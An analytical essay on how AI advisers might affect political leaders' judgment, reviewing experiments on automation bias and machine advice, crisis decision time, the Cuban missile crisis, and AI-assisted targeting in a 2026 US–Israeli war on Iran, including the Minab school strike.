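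Later work is more encouraging about whether people can learn to forecast. In the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that Tetlock helped lead, the best forecasters knew more about politics, were more open-minded and spent longer updating their forecasts. They also benefited from training in probability and from working in teams, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Expertise helps with only some questions. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to borders.

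Tetlock's original study did not measure most of the six components. Participants answered questions he had framed about events they mostly could not influence. They did not have to choose between aims or defend a policy in public. A finance minister could be bad at predicting exchange rates and still know to phone the union leader before announcing a cut. But the study is strong evidence against trusting a leader's instinct about what will happen just because she has long experience. Prediction is also where an AI adviser is most likely to be better than she is.

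### A novice leader with expert advisers

Many leaders have had human advisers who knew far more than they did. Saunders concludes that an experienced team can't fully make up for an inexperienced leader in decisions about war. She uses "experience" to mean knowledge of foreign policy, rather than of running large organisations. She describes three ways in which a leader's experience matters.

A leader's knowledge of a subject affects the advice he gets in three ways. First, a leader who knows the subject can supervise his advisers by asking good questions and noticing what is missing, and advisers who expect this check their own work more carefully. Second, a briefing does not make a novice an expert, so when a novice delegates, his advisers can be confident that the decision is really theirs. That can make them overconfident, and they may gather information only on the options they already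 favour. Third, a novice may hear a narrower range of advice, because he has more to fear from a famous adviser who disagrees with him and is more likely to sideline that adviser. The others may then offer him plans that look more certain than they are.

Saunders compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, because several of the same people advised both presidents. George H. W. Bush had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, director of the CIA and vice president. His son, George W. Bush, had almost no foreign policy experience.

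In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush asked for a briefing on how the US might attack Iraqi forces. Before he received it, Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, and Colin Powell, the top military officer, asked one question after another about the plan at the Pentagon and judged parts of it unwise. The next day the president and his national security adviser asked many more questions and concluded that the military was not ready. Powell had proposed containing Iraq rather than attacking it, and that same month Cheney suggested he take the proposal to the president in a private meeting. After the war had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, Bush decided against going on to remove Saddam Hussein, which he thought would mean occupying a hostile country.

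By 2003 Cheney was vice president and Powell was secretary of state. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, controlled postwar planning and wanted a small force. The younger Bush asked his national security adviser, "A humanitarian army is going to follow our army into Iraq, right?" On 5 March he asked about postwar plans, and General Tommy Franks told him there would be "lord mayors" in the major cities and towns, which seemed to satisfy him. Powell was sceptical about the war, but his main achievement was getting Bush to involve the United Nations. The administration then used his reputation as a sceptic by having him present its case there.

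Saunders uses Bush's inexperience to explain why his administration examined the risks of a small invasion force so poorly, not why he wanted to invade. Officials may instead have avoided looking closely because they feared what they would find, or because planning for a long occupation would have undermined their claim that the war would be easy. Saunders accepts that both motives played a part, but she points out that the administration was secretive enough to have planned quietly and that postwar trouble was bound to hurt it politically.

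The younger Bush had also changed by the time he sent more troops to Iraq in 2007. He was questioning his advisers, listening to outside experts and overruling powerful opponents of the plan. Saunders takes this as a sign of growing experience. That is plausible, but the war had been going badly for nearly four years, which would make most people ask more questions.

Two wars can't establish a general rule, especially when the attacks of September 2001 came between them. Other political scientists have studied advisers' influence using records of 2,685 US foreign policy meetings held between 1947 and 1988. They estimated how hawkish, or ready to favour force, each of the 1,134 participants was by comparing their biographies with those of officials who had answered surveys. The expected number of conflictual decisions towards adversaries was more than three times as high with the most hawkish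 group of advisers as with the most dovish. A president's own hawkishness had no clear effect, though the sample included only eight presidents.

Hawkish advisers had no less influence under experienced presidents than under inexperienced ones. So experience may not protect a leader from the general slant of the advice. It could still help a leader notice that nobody has planned for what follows an invasion, but the researchers did not measure whether it does.

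Parts of Saunders's argument apply directly to AI advisers. A leader who does not realise that an occupying army needs a plan for policing may not ask a machine for one either. But Cheney had reasons to prepare carefully for a president who would spot a weak plan, whereas an AI system has no career or reputation at stake, so an experienced leader may get less extra care from it than from a human adviser. An AI adviser may be safer for a novice in one respect, because he can ask it very basic questions in private and needn't worry that it will resign and criticise him publicly.

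### An adviser that is always right

Suppose an AI adviser can tell a leader exactly what will follow from any option she describes. If she ends the fuel subsidy in May, the currency will recover, but 200,000 people will go hungry over the summer. If she phases it out over two years, nobody will go hungry, but hospitals will run short of imported medicine.

She no longer needs to guess whether the union leader is bluffing or what the public will bear, and she can get the timing right by asking about each month in turn. Berlin more or less concedes this. He retells a story in which somebody asked the British prime minister Lord Salisbury on what principle he decided whether to go to war. Salisbury replied that he decided whether to take an umbrella by looking at the sky. Berlin writes that if there were a reliable science of political weather-forecasting, people would condemn this method as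 too subjective, but he thought such a science was still very far off.

The leader must still supply three components of judgment herself. She must frame the question, because the adviser only tells her about options that somebody has thought of, and one that nobody has raised, such as a loan from a neighbouring country, might avoid both harms. She must also weigh hunger against the shortage of medicine, which a forecast can't do for her, and answer for the choice she makes.

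Weber's view of responsibility explains why she can't hand over the last of these. An official can carry out an order he disagrees with because his superior answers for it. A leader who treats the adviser's recommendation as an order is acting like an official, but she has no superior to answer for it, and the adviser can't lose an election. Following the recommendation is still her decision, and if parliament asks why she let hospitals run short, "the adviser recommended it" gives her critics no reasons to examine.

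Aristotle considers a version of the opposing view, that we could simply obey the wise, just as people who want to be healthy obey doctors without learning medicine. Part of his answer is that being good requires choosing good acts for their own sake, not just doing them. He adds that practical wisdom would be worth having even if it produced nothing.

A defender of deference can reply that this is about the leader's virtue, which matters less than whether people eat. If she knows that relying on her own judgment will leave more people hungry, for no gain she values, she is protecting her integrity at their expense. Weber's ethic of responsibility seems to favour following the adviser, since it requires her to account for foreseeable results, and she can foresee that overruling the adviser will make them worse. She can also follow the adviser without giving up responsibility. Ministers already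 answer for bridges they could not have designed, and she could answer for having chosen this adviser and for continuing to trust it.

The defender might go further and let the adviser weigh the aims too. Perhaps it can predict what she would choose after a year's reflection, or what most citizens would choose if they knew all the facts. Her only remaining task would then be to answer for the result.

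This last step is harder to justify, because there is no track record to check for trade-offs between hunger and medicine. She can test a prediction of her own considered view only by considering the question herself, so she would need to keep the ability the adviser is supposed to replace. Testing a prediction about the citizens would mean informing and asking them, which is a large part of what democratic politics is for.

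If the leader wants to be convinced by the adviser's reasons instead of deferring, she needs what Aristotle calls understanding, the ability to judge soundly what someone else says about practical matters. She has to know enough about fuel, food and hospitals to tell whether the reasons are good, though she does not have to devise the policy herself.

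## Experiments on whether people follow machine advice

A leader who is able to judge an adviser's reasons may still not do so. In experiments on machine advice, people make three mistakes. They follow the advice when available evidence shows that it is wrong (automation bias), reject it even when it is better than their own view (algorithm aversion), or follow it only when it confirms what they already think (selective adherence).

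Suppose an AI adviser warns a foreign minister that a neighbour is about to close a strait. She shows automation bias if she acts on the warning despite strong evidence from her embassy that it is mistaken. She shows algorithm aversion if she dismisses a well-founded warning because it came from software. She shows selective adherence if she accepts the warning because she has always distrusted the neighbour, and would have ignored a reassuring forecast.

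Automation bias is the closest of these patterns to wholesale deference. A leader who follows advice only when it matches what she already believes is not deferring, but the advice won't correct her mistakes either.

### Friend or foe

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants practised five times with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. After most answers, they received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

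People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20% for people with the least experience and knowledge of AI, rose to 25%, then fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. A minister who has used a chatbot for a few months may well have close to the level of experience at which people switched most often.

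Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the fall at the upper end rests on a small group. The curve also shows who relies on AI more, but not who relies on it too much. Participants had scored only 53% in practice, on a task where guessing gives 50%, so many of them had good reason to take the advice and switch.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured mistakes more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier experiment who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and the comparison group 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds where the AI was right. When it was wrong,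 the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences.

Participants were told that some advisers had been extensively tested and that others were still in testing. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the extensively tested advisers, but the description made almost no difference to how often the public switched.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected the AI's correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would indicate strong algorithm aversion. The true figure is probably lower, because they counted anyone who kept their first answer when the AI was right as rejecting its advice, and many of these people had probably given the right answer already. Kahn and colleagues seem not to have excluded such cases, since their 1,592 rounds for the public are about as many as one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice.

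Military training may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but we can't be sure from this comparison because the groups differed in other ways. The public took the test three years earlier, in nine countries. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% during practice against the public's 52%, although they still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for this.

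Horowitz and Kahn note that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior military staff, not for people in the White House. A president deciding whether to shoot one down has to weigh the risk of war, and he cannot check that decision against a chart of wing shapes.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

A chatbot gives reasons for its answers, which could help people spot its mistakes or persuade them to accept those mistakes. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this on 1,372 people, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult ChatGPT while they worked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the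 tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with a chatbot got 71% right when it was instructed to answer correctly and 32% when it was instructed to answer wrongly. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Their average confidence was 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, and it was not significantly lower among those who had faced more puzzles with a faulty chatbot.

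Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The 80% figure probably exaggerates how often it happened. Some participants would have chosen the tempting answer anyway, and someone who works out a wrong answer and then sees the chatbot agree has not deferred to it. People may also have asked for help mainly with the puzzles they found hardest. The drop from 46% to 32% correct, or about one answer in seven, is a better measure of the harm because the experiment randomized who had the chatbot and when it was wrong.

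In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72% against 75%). Accuracy seems to have fallen because, under the limit, people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer were less likely to find the right one themselves.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They still accepted most of the chatbot's wrong advice, but they rejected 42% of it, compared with 20% for participants without money or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than just more suspicious.

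A head of government has far more at stake than the experiment's 20 cents, but seldom learns within seconds whether a decision was right. The same participants received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show how much either would have helped alone.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Leaders sometimes do best to admit that nobody knows the answer yet and wait for better information. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

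This table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer by saying "I don't know" or the equivalent. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining.

| Experiment | People | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
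| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In every experiment except the last, participants could choose whether to ask the AI. In the last, its answer appeared automatically, but this made little difference to the results. An official who finds an AI summary at the top of a document may therefore be affected much as if she had asked for one.

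With no money at stake, people with AI got 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it. Some people with AI must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI were also much more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 for those without it.

Money made people more careful. They asked the AI less often when they had the choice, and the share they got right with AI rose from 7–11% to 14–17%. In two of the three experiments with money, it also led people with AI to say "I don't know" significantly more often, though still far less often than people without AI. Money raised the rate of these answers by similar amounts with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect.

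They argue that people were not delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who can't remember a uniform, and has often had correct answers from chatbots, has a fair reason to trust one. It is more worrying that the money improved people's accuracy without telling them anything new about the AI, which means they could have been more careful from the start.

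When the researchers tried more advanced models, the models often answered most of these questions correctly. It is still unknown whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent with an AI that is usually right, and this is the question that matters most for a good strategic adviser.

The same change could do harm in government, although government is a long way from film trivia. Suppose an intelligence service tells the cabinet that it can't yet say whether a rival's military exercise is cover for an attack. If the AI adviser then puts the chance of an attack at 35%, ministers may treat the question as answered and stop looking for more evidence. The service would at least have warned them that it didn't know, whereas the participants in these experiments got no such warning.

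### Officials, police officers and crisis professionals

Experiments on officials, who have training and experience that most survey participants lack, show less sign of automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers' jobs. In the first two, 1,509 people saw predictions of teachers' performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment, people showed selective adherence, following a prediction more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's social group, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

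The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had recently caused a scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If they are right, a well-publicised failure can change how officials treat machine advice, but nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

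In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three short scenarios, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each chose one of two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the places. In the robbery scenario, only one place was near the motorway, which other officers had told the researchers was the usual escape route.

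Officers rated their trust in recommendations on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.3 for recommendations that fitted professional experience and 4.7 to 5.0 for those that did not. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers don't blindly trust AI and can correct some of its errors. The evidence for this is limited, because the scenarios had no right answer, and the officers still gave fairly high ratings to recommendations that went against experience. But the results should worry anyone who hopes that an AI adviser will correct a leader's prejudices. A president convinced that a rival only understands force may readily accept advice to threaten it and distrust advice to negotiate, however good the AI's explanations are.

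Christopher Whyte has tested people whose work is closer to a leader's. According to the Wilder School at Virginia Commonwealth University, where he works, he ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. He compared crises with no AI, with AI as a decision aid, and with an AI that had authority to make decisions itself. When the AI was in charge, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. When it was only an aid, they behaved much as people usually do in a crisis. The school also describes a simulation Whyte ran with almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals from four countries, who responded to interference by a foreign government. The school warns that AI can upset how such professionals think about their own abilities.

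These results suggest that professionals become wary when an AI openly takes over a decision. An adviser that only makes recommendations may cause less alarm, even if ministers accept nearly all of them. The results don't show whether participants would have followed bad advice.

### Why the results conflict

The researchers measured different things:

| Experiments | Did people have to answer before seeing advice? | How could they notice a mistake? | What did the researchers measure? |
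|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Yes | By looking at the aircraft, in the easier rounds | Switching after advice, right or wrong |
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes | By looking at the aircraft | Switching to a wrong answer |
| Shaw and Nave | No | By solving the puzzle | Accuracy, and following wrong advice |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | No | By remembering the film | Declining to answer |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | No | By reading the other evidence | Following an algorithm more than a human |
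| Selten and colleagues | No | There was no right answer | Trust in the advice |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias and Shaw and Nave found a great deal, but both could be right, because people may follow a bad algorithm no more than a bad human expert and still do worse with either than they would alone. In the aircraft experiments, the young people whom Kahn and colleagues compared with the cadets also switched about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. If this holds in government, a cabinet should worry about an AI adviser for much the same reasons as a persuasive chief of staff, though the AI can also advise on every subject at once.

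Answering before seeing the advice probably also affects whether people follow it. In the aircraft experiments, everyone committed to an answer first, and wrong advice changed relatively few answers. People with a chatbot could ask it before they had thought about the question. A first answer gives people something to compare the advice with, but also a position to defend, which could encourage selective adherence. None of these experiments varied only the order of answer and advice, so they can't show how large its effect is.

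People also can't catch a machine's mistake if they have no way to check its answer. They can look at an aircraft's tail on the screen or patiently work through the bat-and-ball puzzle, but someone who never saw *Bend It Like Beckham* can only guess the colour of the uniform. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. Many strategic questions are more like the film questions than the aircraft ones, because the evidence that would expose a mistake is secret or doesn't exist yet.

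Participants differed in their attitudes and experience. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. The West Point cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but less convinced that it is more accurate than people. The police officers could draw on their training and work, so they may have had more reason to trust their own view than people solving trick puzzles did.

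The advisers in these experiments also made far more mistakes than a government would accept. The advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft and puzzle experiments, and nearly always in the film experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. A strategic adviser that is right 95% of the time would make fewer mistakes than these systems, but the people checking its advice might be more likely to miss each one.

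### Leaders, staffs and months of use

None of these experiments tested ministers, legislators or heads of government. The closest participants were Whyte's professionals, the civil servants, the police officers and the cadets. Their results give some reason to doubt that experienced officials will simply obey an AI adviser. But these participants mostly dealt with subjects close to their training, whereas a head of government may have to make decisions about matters as different as a banking collapse and a hostage crisis.

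Leaders also have staff, while participants in the aircraft, puzzle and film experiments decided alone. A staff might catch more mistakes, because one official may know something the others don't, or fewer, if each official assumes somebody else has checked. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams, which could also test what happens when an organisation's rules call for more trust in the AI than it deserves.

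The biggest limitation of these experiments is that they were short. The cadets typically took 12 minutes to complete their survey, Shaw and Nave's participants solved seven puzzles, and the police officers read at most three scenarios. Wholesale deference would develop over months or years, as a leader repeatedly saw the adviser prove right and stopped asking her embassies for a second opinion.

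Selten and colleagues raise this problem with their own findings, noting that automation bias occurs mainly in fields where people have long used highly reliable systems, while AI is fairly new to front-line public work. Officers who weigh its advice against their own experience now may not do so in five years. Long use could also have the opposite effect, if officials learn where the adviser tends to go wrong.

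To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to follow the same officials for months while they used an adviser that was usually right. They could plant occasional mistakes in its advice and see whether the officials caught fewer of them over time. Governments would not allow this with real advice about a war, but they could allow it in crisis exercises.

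## Shorter decision time in a crisis

In an experiment, researchers choose how long people have to answer, but in a crisis the limit depends on opponents and events. A leader who would normally question her AI adviser may not have time to.

Decision time is what remains between learning of an event and the last moment at which a response still works, less the time needed to verify the news, analyse it and carry out orders:

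decision time = (last useful moment − moment of learning) − (verification + analysis + execution)

Suppose a government learns at noon that a rival is loading soldiers onto ships to seize one of its islands. Its own troops must reach the island by midnight to stop them. Officials need three hours to confirm the report, four to work out the options and two to fly the troops in. That leaves ministers three hours to argue about what to do.

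AI can change both parts of the sum. Say it helps the rival to sail five hours sooner, and helps the government to do its seven hours of checking and analysis in two:

| Who uses AI | Hours until a response is too late | Hours to verify, analyse and carry out | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 9 | 3 hours |
| Only the rival | 7 | 9 | None (2 hours short) |
| Both | 7 | 4 | 3 hours |
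| Only the government | 12 | 4 | 8 hours |

If only the rival uses AI, the government has to save time somewhere. It can't shorten the two-hour flight, and officials can hurry the checks only a little. The easiest thing to drop is the debate among ministers, because a meeting has no minimum length.

If both sides use AI, the ministers regain their three hours only by accepting the AI's verification and analysis unchecked. If they have staff repeat the work by hand, they are again two hours short. A government trying to keep pace with a rival can therefore end up deferring to its adviser without having decided to trust it.

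If the government uses AI and its rival does not, the government gains five hours, which ministers could use to think or to act first. If they acted first, the rival would have to react faster and might hand more of its own decisions to software.

AI can give people more time to respond to a threat by delivering the warning sooner. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the time a threat warning takes to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The crew can use nearly all of those 20 or 30 minutes to get out of the way. But AI can't change the flight time of an intercontinental missile, which is about half an hour. That left Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, only minutes to decide.

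### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a good benchmark for the value of extra time. On Sunday 14 October, an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where Soviet crews were installing nuclear missiles. Analysts recognised the missiles on Monday, and President John F. Kennedy heard about them on Tuesday morning.

On that first day, Kennedy and his advisers mostly discussed air strikes. They disagreed over whether to bomb only the missile sites or airfields as well, and whether to invade afterwards. Kennedy said they were certainly going to take out the missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, raised the option of a naval blockade that evening, but few supported it yet.

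Several days of argument changed most of their minds. George Ball, a senior State Department official, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, objected that a surprise attack would look like Pearl Harbor. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and Soviet crews might fire any that survived. A blockade would give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a chance to back down, and the president could still bomb the sites if it failed.

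Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey.

If Kennedy had been forced to decide within an hour during the Cuban missile crisis, he would probably have ordered an air strike. In a television interview in December 1962, he said that he and his advisers would probably have chosen less prudently if they had had to act in the first 24 hours. A strike would have killed Soviet soldiers, about 40,000 of whom were in Cuba, several times the American estimate. Soviet forces might have responded with short-range nuclear weapons that Washington did not know they had there.

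This doesn't prove that more time always helps. The air force needed time to prepare a large strike, so Kennedy could have reversed an order given in the first hour. Waiting was also risky because Soviet crews kept working on the sites and had some missiles ready to fire before the crisis ended. The extra days were useful because the advisers disagreed and could debate their options. If they had spent those days reading the same AI recommendation, they might not have changed their minds.

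AI that recognised the missiles as soon as the film was developed might have saved most of the two days between the flight and Kennedy's briefing, giving him nearly eight days before his announcement instead of six. But an AI strategic adviser working from the same intelligence reports as his human advisers would not have known about the short-range nuclear weapons either. It could have recommended a strike on the first morning, before anyone had argued against one.

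### Maven and the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gives more recent evidence of how a military uses the time AI saves. American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, sensor readings and intelligence reports. Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents within the system.

Before the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that Maven helped choose the weapons. Two people familiar with the system told the Post that it had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, said that processes that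 once took hours or days now took seconds, but that people would always make the final decision to shoot.

By The Washington Institute's count, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 within 38 days.

People may have had more than 86 seconds to review each target, because several teams could have worked in parallel. Twenty teams, for example, would each have had 50 targets to review in the day, or about 29 minutes per target.

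Much of the review probably took place before the war. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military selects fixed targets in advance from lists built up over decades and examined by military lawyers. Reviewers would then look at them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Twenty teams with 48 hours would have had an average of about 58 minutes per target. But they could also have approved most at a glance and spent the time on a few difficult ones, so the headline rate does not show how long any review took.

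Critics worry that reviews were too short. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), refers to growing concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

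One of the five witnesses was Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official. He says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target. He adds that because machines now combine so much of the intelligence, a flaw in their design can cause outsized problems. Both concerns are plausible, but he doesn't say how many minutes operators spend on each target, which we would need to know to judge the first.

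### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, lists at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. An Iranian prosecutor revised the total from 168 to 156. Many people suspected that AI had chosen the target.

The military's preliminary inquiry pointed instead to old data, according to The New York Times (2026). The building had once been part of the Iranian Revolutionary Guards' naval base next door. From 2013 to 2016, a fence went up between the two, and the school gained public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. Data from the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target, and officers at Central Command used that data to set the coordinates. Investigators considered whether AI was to blame,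 but officials thought human error much more likely.

The Times compares the strike to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The CIA had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of outdated maps, and military planners assumed the CIA had checked the site. So officers can approve a bad target from a trusted source even when no AI is involved.

Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the Minab strike. Software could have compared recent satellite images with older ones and shown the new walls and entrance. Reviewers would normally have requested such a comparison if they had noticed something odd, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

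In July, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources told CNN that the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

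If this account is right, the commanders saved time by skipping verification despite a machine's warning to check, so they were not deferring to the machine. The deadline was also partly their own side's choice, since the United States and Israel decided when to start the war. Once it had started, though, they had good military reasons to hit targets before Iran could respond.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that, given the operation's speed and scale, older targets may not have received updated checks. If Maven allowed planners to prepare so many strikes at once, it may have added to the backlog that analysts could not clear. O'Connor mentions media reports that blame over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings, but the public evidence for over-reliance is much weaker than the evidence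 for old data.

UN-appointed experts separately found in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). This is compatible with the preliminary inquiry, because the missile could have hit the building that officers chose even though they were wrong about what it was. The experts also called the school "clearly identifiable", which suggests that a proper check would have caught the mistake.

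A fuller answer may be in a report that the Pentagon has not released. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an initial version in April, but the findings were still secret in late November. As of early July, the Defense Intelligence Agency had not begun the detailed review that normally follows such a strike. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review.

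Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that no one checks a decision afterwards, whether a person or a machine made it. Without that check, officers can't learn from Minab whether AI is making their decisions better or worse.

### Fast targeting and slow strategy

Maven can rank a radar station above a fuel depot as a target, but the ranking doesn't show whether destroying either will make Iran's leaders accept a president's terms, which is a question of strategy. There is no public evidence that an AI system recommended the war, or that AI gave President Trump less time to decide whether to start it.

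O'Connor examines what the speed achieved. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling the White House that American forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Yet in late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

Cooper has claimed success on narrower terms, saying that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. But in The Jerusalem Post's *Former CENTCOM deputy cmdr. discusses significant US-Israeli Iran war failures*, a former deputy commander of his command calls the failure to destroy Iran's missiles and drones the most significant one.

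AI may not deserve much of the blame for this. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed "yet again", even with AI's help. The United States also had overwhelming firepower in Korea and Vietnam, and leaders confused the number of targets destroyed with progress long before Maven. AI makes this mistake easier by producing impressive numbers sooner. A president who hears that his forces hit 1,000 targets in a day may not ask what hitting the next 12,000 would achieve.

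The war may have affected decision time more for the other side. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Other governments may conclude that their own leaders could die before deciding how to respond, and so plan to act at the first warning or authorise commanders to respond without their leaders' approval. Either plan would leave less time for political judgment in the next crisis, even if the warning was false.

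### Does time pressure increase reliance on AI?

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people in a hurry follow AI advice more readily. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a time limit did not make people follow more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they already followed most of them without a limit, so there was fairly little room for an increase.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, found a larger effect. They gave people between 10 and 25 seconds to predict each student's performance with an AI's help. People with more time were more likely to move away from the AI's answer when it was wrong. The answer seems to have acted as an anchor, a starting point that people adjusted if they had time.

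Time pressure may also affect some people more than others. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues gave people logic puzzles and several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed how people used each kind, and those who tended to over-rely on AI used it differently from those who did not. A cabinet could therefore learn from testing how its members use an AI adviser under time pressure.

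People under pressure can also misread correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew had only a few minutes to decide whether to fire. The ship's combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking plane might.

Heads of government usually have hours or days to decide rather than seconds, and haste may matter for them mainly because it limits what they can read. In a week, a leader can compare separate analyses from the foreign ministry, the intelligence services and an ally, but in an hour the AI adviser's paper may be the only one available. The leader would then be more likely to follow it, even without being more trusting than usual. None of the experiments measured this effect.

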